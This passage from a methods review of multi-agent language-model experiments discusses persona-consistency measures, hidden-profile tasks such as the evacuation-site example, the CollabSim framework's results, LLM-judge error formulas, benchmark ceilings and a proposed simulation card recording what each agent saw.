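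**Persona consistency** has no equally simple standard measure. One option is to remove the speakers' names from a transcript and ask people to match each turn to a role description. If they match a share *p* correctly and there are *n* roles, then

*C* = (*p* − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*)

is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect matching. With three roles and 80% correct, *C* is 0.7. A fall from the first third of the conversation to the last would suggest drift. This measures how recognisable a role is, not whether it influenced the answer. It also counts against a critic who sounds less critical because someone has fixed the plan, so the readers should mark changes that have a stated reason.

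### Tasks with a hidden profile

A hidden-profile task tests whether a group can combine what its members know. All members have the same shared facts, which favour a wrong choice. Each member also has private facts, which point to the right choice when the group pools them. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the idea in 1985. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis of such experiments with people, in which groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones.

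Li, Naito and Shirado adapted the method to language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In one of their 65 tasks, four agents have to choose an evacuation site. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where a mudslide has blocked the trails. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The agents have to combine these facts to see why North Hill is the right choice.

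Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate contexts, because the groups also had private information. In a further test on 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 92.6% of the time when every agent had to reveal all its facts in its first message, up from 3.7%. Separate contexts therefore did little harm once the agents had shared their information.

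The 3.7% is suspiciously low, since GPT-4.1 groups averaged about 32% on 58 tasks with four agents. The real improvement may therefore be smaller. The agents also didn't know that others had different facts. In a test on three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about 20% to 36.7% when the agents were told this, and to 46.7% when they were told to share everything. People who build real agent teams can give such instructions, so the headline result exaggerates the problem they face.

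As with the mazes, one-pass role-play would remove the difficulty instead of testing it, because every fact would be in the same context.

### What CollabSim measures

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for running this kind of experiment with newer models. It includes a hidden-profile task and three others, in which agents trade goods, choose between private and group investments, or explain a route on a map. Researchers can limit messages, change the group size or let agents see more of one another's work. After every action, the software prompts each agent to describe the situation, its partners' intentions and its own plans.

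In the basic hidden-profile task, GPT-5.5 agents voted correctly 100% of the time, Qwen3.6 agents 66.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents 0%. Each group had three members, and every score in the table is a multiple of one third. This suggests that each result comes from a single group, which is far too small a sample to rank the models. When Chen, Sun and colleagues added advice from theories of human collaboration, Qwen's score fell to zero, but if there were only three votes, that could easily be chance.

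The process measures also have problems. Llama agents all voted for the wrong candidate, yet they reported an average confidence of 0.94 in their shared understanding, about the same as the 0.93 reported by GPT-5.5 agents, who all chose correctly. Agents' own reports are therefore a poor substitute for checking which facts reached the group.

The map task has a more useful comparison for the design above. When the guide could see the route as the follower drew it, accuracy rose from 52% to 98% for GPT-5.5 and also rose for Claude and Llama, but fell from 52% to 23% for Qwen. *CollabSim* has no condition in which one context holds both maps, so it can't show how separating the agents affected accuracy.

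### Judges and benchmarks

When answers vary in form, researchers often have another model grade them. Suppose the judge accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of right ones. A system with true accuracy *a* then gets a score of

*f* + *a*(1 − *f* − *m*)

If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones for every arrangement, a true lead of 3 points shrinks only to 2.7. Error rates that differ between arrangements distort the comparison more. A confident summary of a long discussion, for example, might make the judge more likely to accept a team's wrong answer. If half of each arrangement's answers are wrong, and the judge accepts 10% of the team's wrong answers but 5% of the single model's, the team gains an undeserved 2.5 points.

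Zhou and colleagues warn that their GPT-4 judge may favour certain styles of language and sometimes make unreasonable judgments, but they consider its scores informative when averaged over many dialogues. Tran and Kiela describe a separate judge in their main text, but state in their appendix that the same model graded the answers. Their judge also had to decide whether the correct answer was "present" in the response, which could reward a response that names several candidates.

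Where possible, a program should compare each answer with a known solution. Otherwise, the judge should be a language model from a different family than the models being tested, and it should see only the final answer, not the discussion or the name of the arrangement. People should grade a random sample of answers from each arrangement to check that the judge makes similar mistakes on all of them.

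Easy benchmarks also hide differences between a single model and a team. If a model already solves 95% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a perfect team could solve only eight more. To avoid this problem, Bertalanič and Fortuna used GSM-Hard instead of the standard GSM8K maths problems. GSM-Hard changes the numbers in the problems, which also makes memorised answers less useful.

Harder questions are better, as long as the researchers don't keep only the ones their own single agent got wrong. They can select questions with a different model, or run the single agent again on the final set.

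### Recording who saw what

Papers don't always state whether one model wrote every speaker's lines. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code for the well-known simulated town of Park and colleagues (2023) to learn how it generated conversations, and found that an early version worked much like Zhou and colleagues' script mode.

One proposal is that researchers publish a "simulation card" with every simulation. The card would record whether there was one agent or several, what information each had, what kind of agents they were, and whether people took part. It would also cover the platform, subject area, intended use, measures of success, ethical considerations and known limitations.

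For the experiment above, the field on information needs more detail. The card should list the role instructions, documents, earlier messages and thinking tokens in the context of every call to the model. It should also give the model's exact version, the order of speakers, and the tokens requested and used. The entry for the critic in version 5 might list its own instructions, the draft plan and all public messages, and note that its context excluded the price list, the spending limit and other agents' reasoning. In version 2, a single entry would cover all three experts, because they shared one context that contained everything.
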